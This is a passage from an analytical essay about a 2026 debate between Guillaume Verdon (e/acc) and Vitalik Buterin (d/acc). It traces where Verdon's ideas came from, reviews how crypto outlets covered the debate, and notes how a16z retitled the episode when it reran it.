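Verdon's fear of a gap between AI developers is more likely to show Buterin's influence. His 2022 notes were mainly about planners and regulators, whereas the gap he described to Hsu resembles the growing lead that Buterin had described to 80,000 Hours in 2024. Verdon could have taken the idea from Buterin, but he could as easily have formed it by watching a few laboratories outspend everyone else. He made much the same point about corporate control to Reason in 2024, before the two debated. He has not credited Buterin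 with the idea, and his remedy is still to let everyone else go faster.

Verdon's willingness to talk things through in 2026 is not a sign of change either, because his critics had already met a polite and thoughtful Verdon when he argued at length. *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* describes several versions of him in that earlier debate. One asked Leahy excellent questions, many of which lack good answers. Another, "the Civil Jezos", was someone to welcome into a discussion, though he got carried away with physics metaphors and wouldn't fully own or disown his positions. The reviewer wished this version were driving e/acc.

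### How people received it

Crypto outlets provided much of the debate's coverage but focused on different things. PANews highlighted Buterin's views on when AGI might arrive. BitcoinEthereumNews treated it as a debate about what Ethereum is for, and discussed grants, investment and which decentralised computing projects might gain. It judged that Ethereum's developers "broadly" agreed with d/acc, but noted that no formal proposal for changing Ethereum dealt with governing AI.

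The article concluded that decentralised technology might help to verify identities and audit models but would do little about access to chips or training data. It preferred this partial answer to "either side's maximalist framing". That description is unfair to Buterin, who had said in 2023 that his list of defences did not deal with superintelligence, but fair enough to Verdon. Neither outlet reported how e/acc supporters or the AI safety camp reacted, or mentioned a listener who had changed sides, so the coverage is evidence of little beyond interest among crypto readers.

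On 9 April a16z reran the conversation on its main podcast, which covers technology in general. The crypto show had billed it as "E/acc vs D/acc", with Verdon under his pseudonym. The new title was *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, with Verdon's real name and neither label. The change is a small sign that the firm didn't expect the labels to attract an audience outside the circles where people had adopted them, though an editor may just have wanted a clearer headline.
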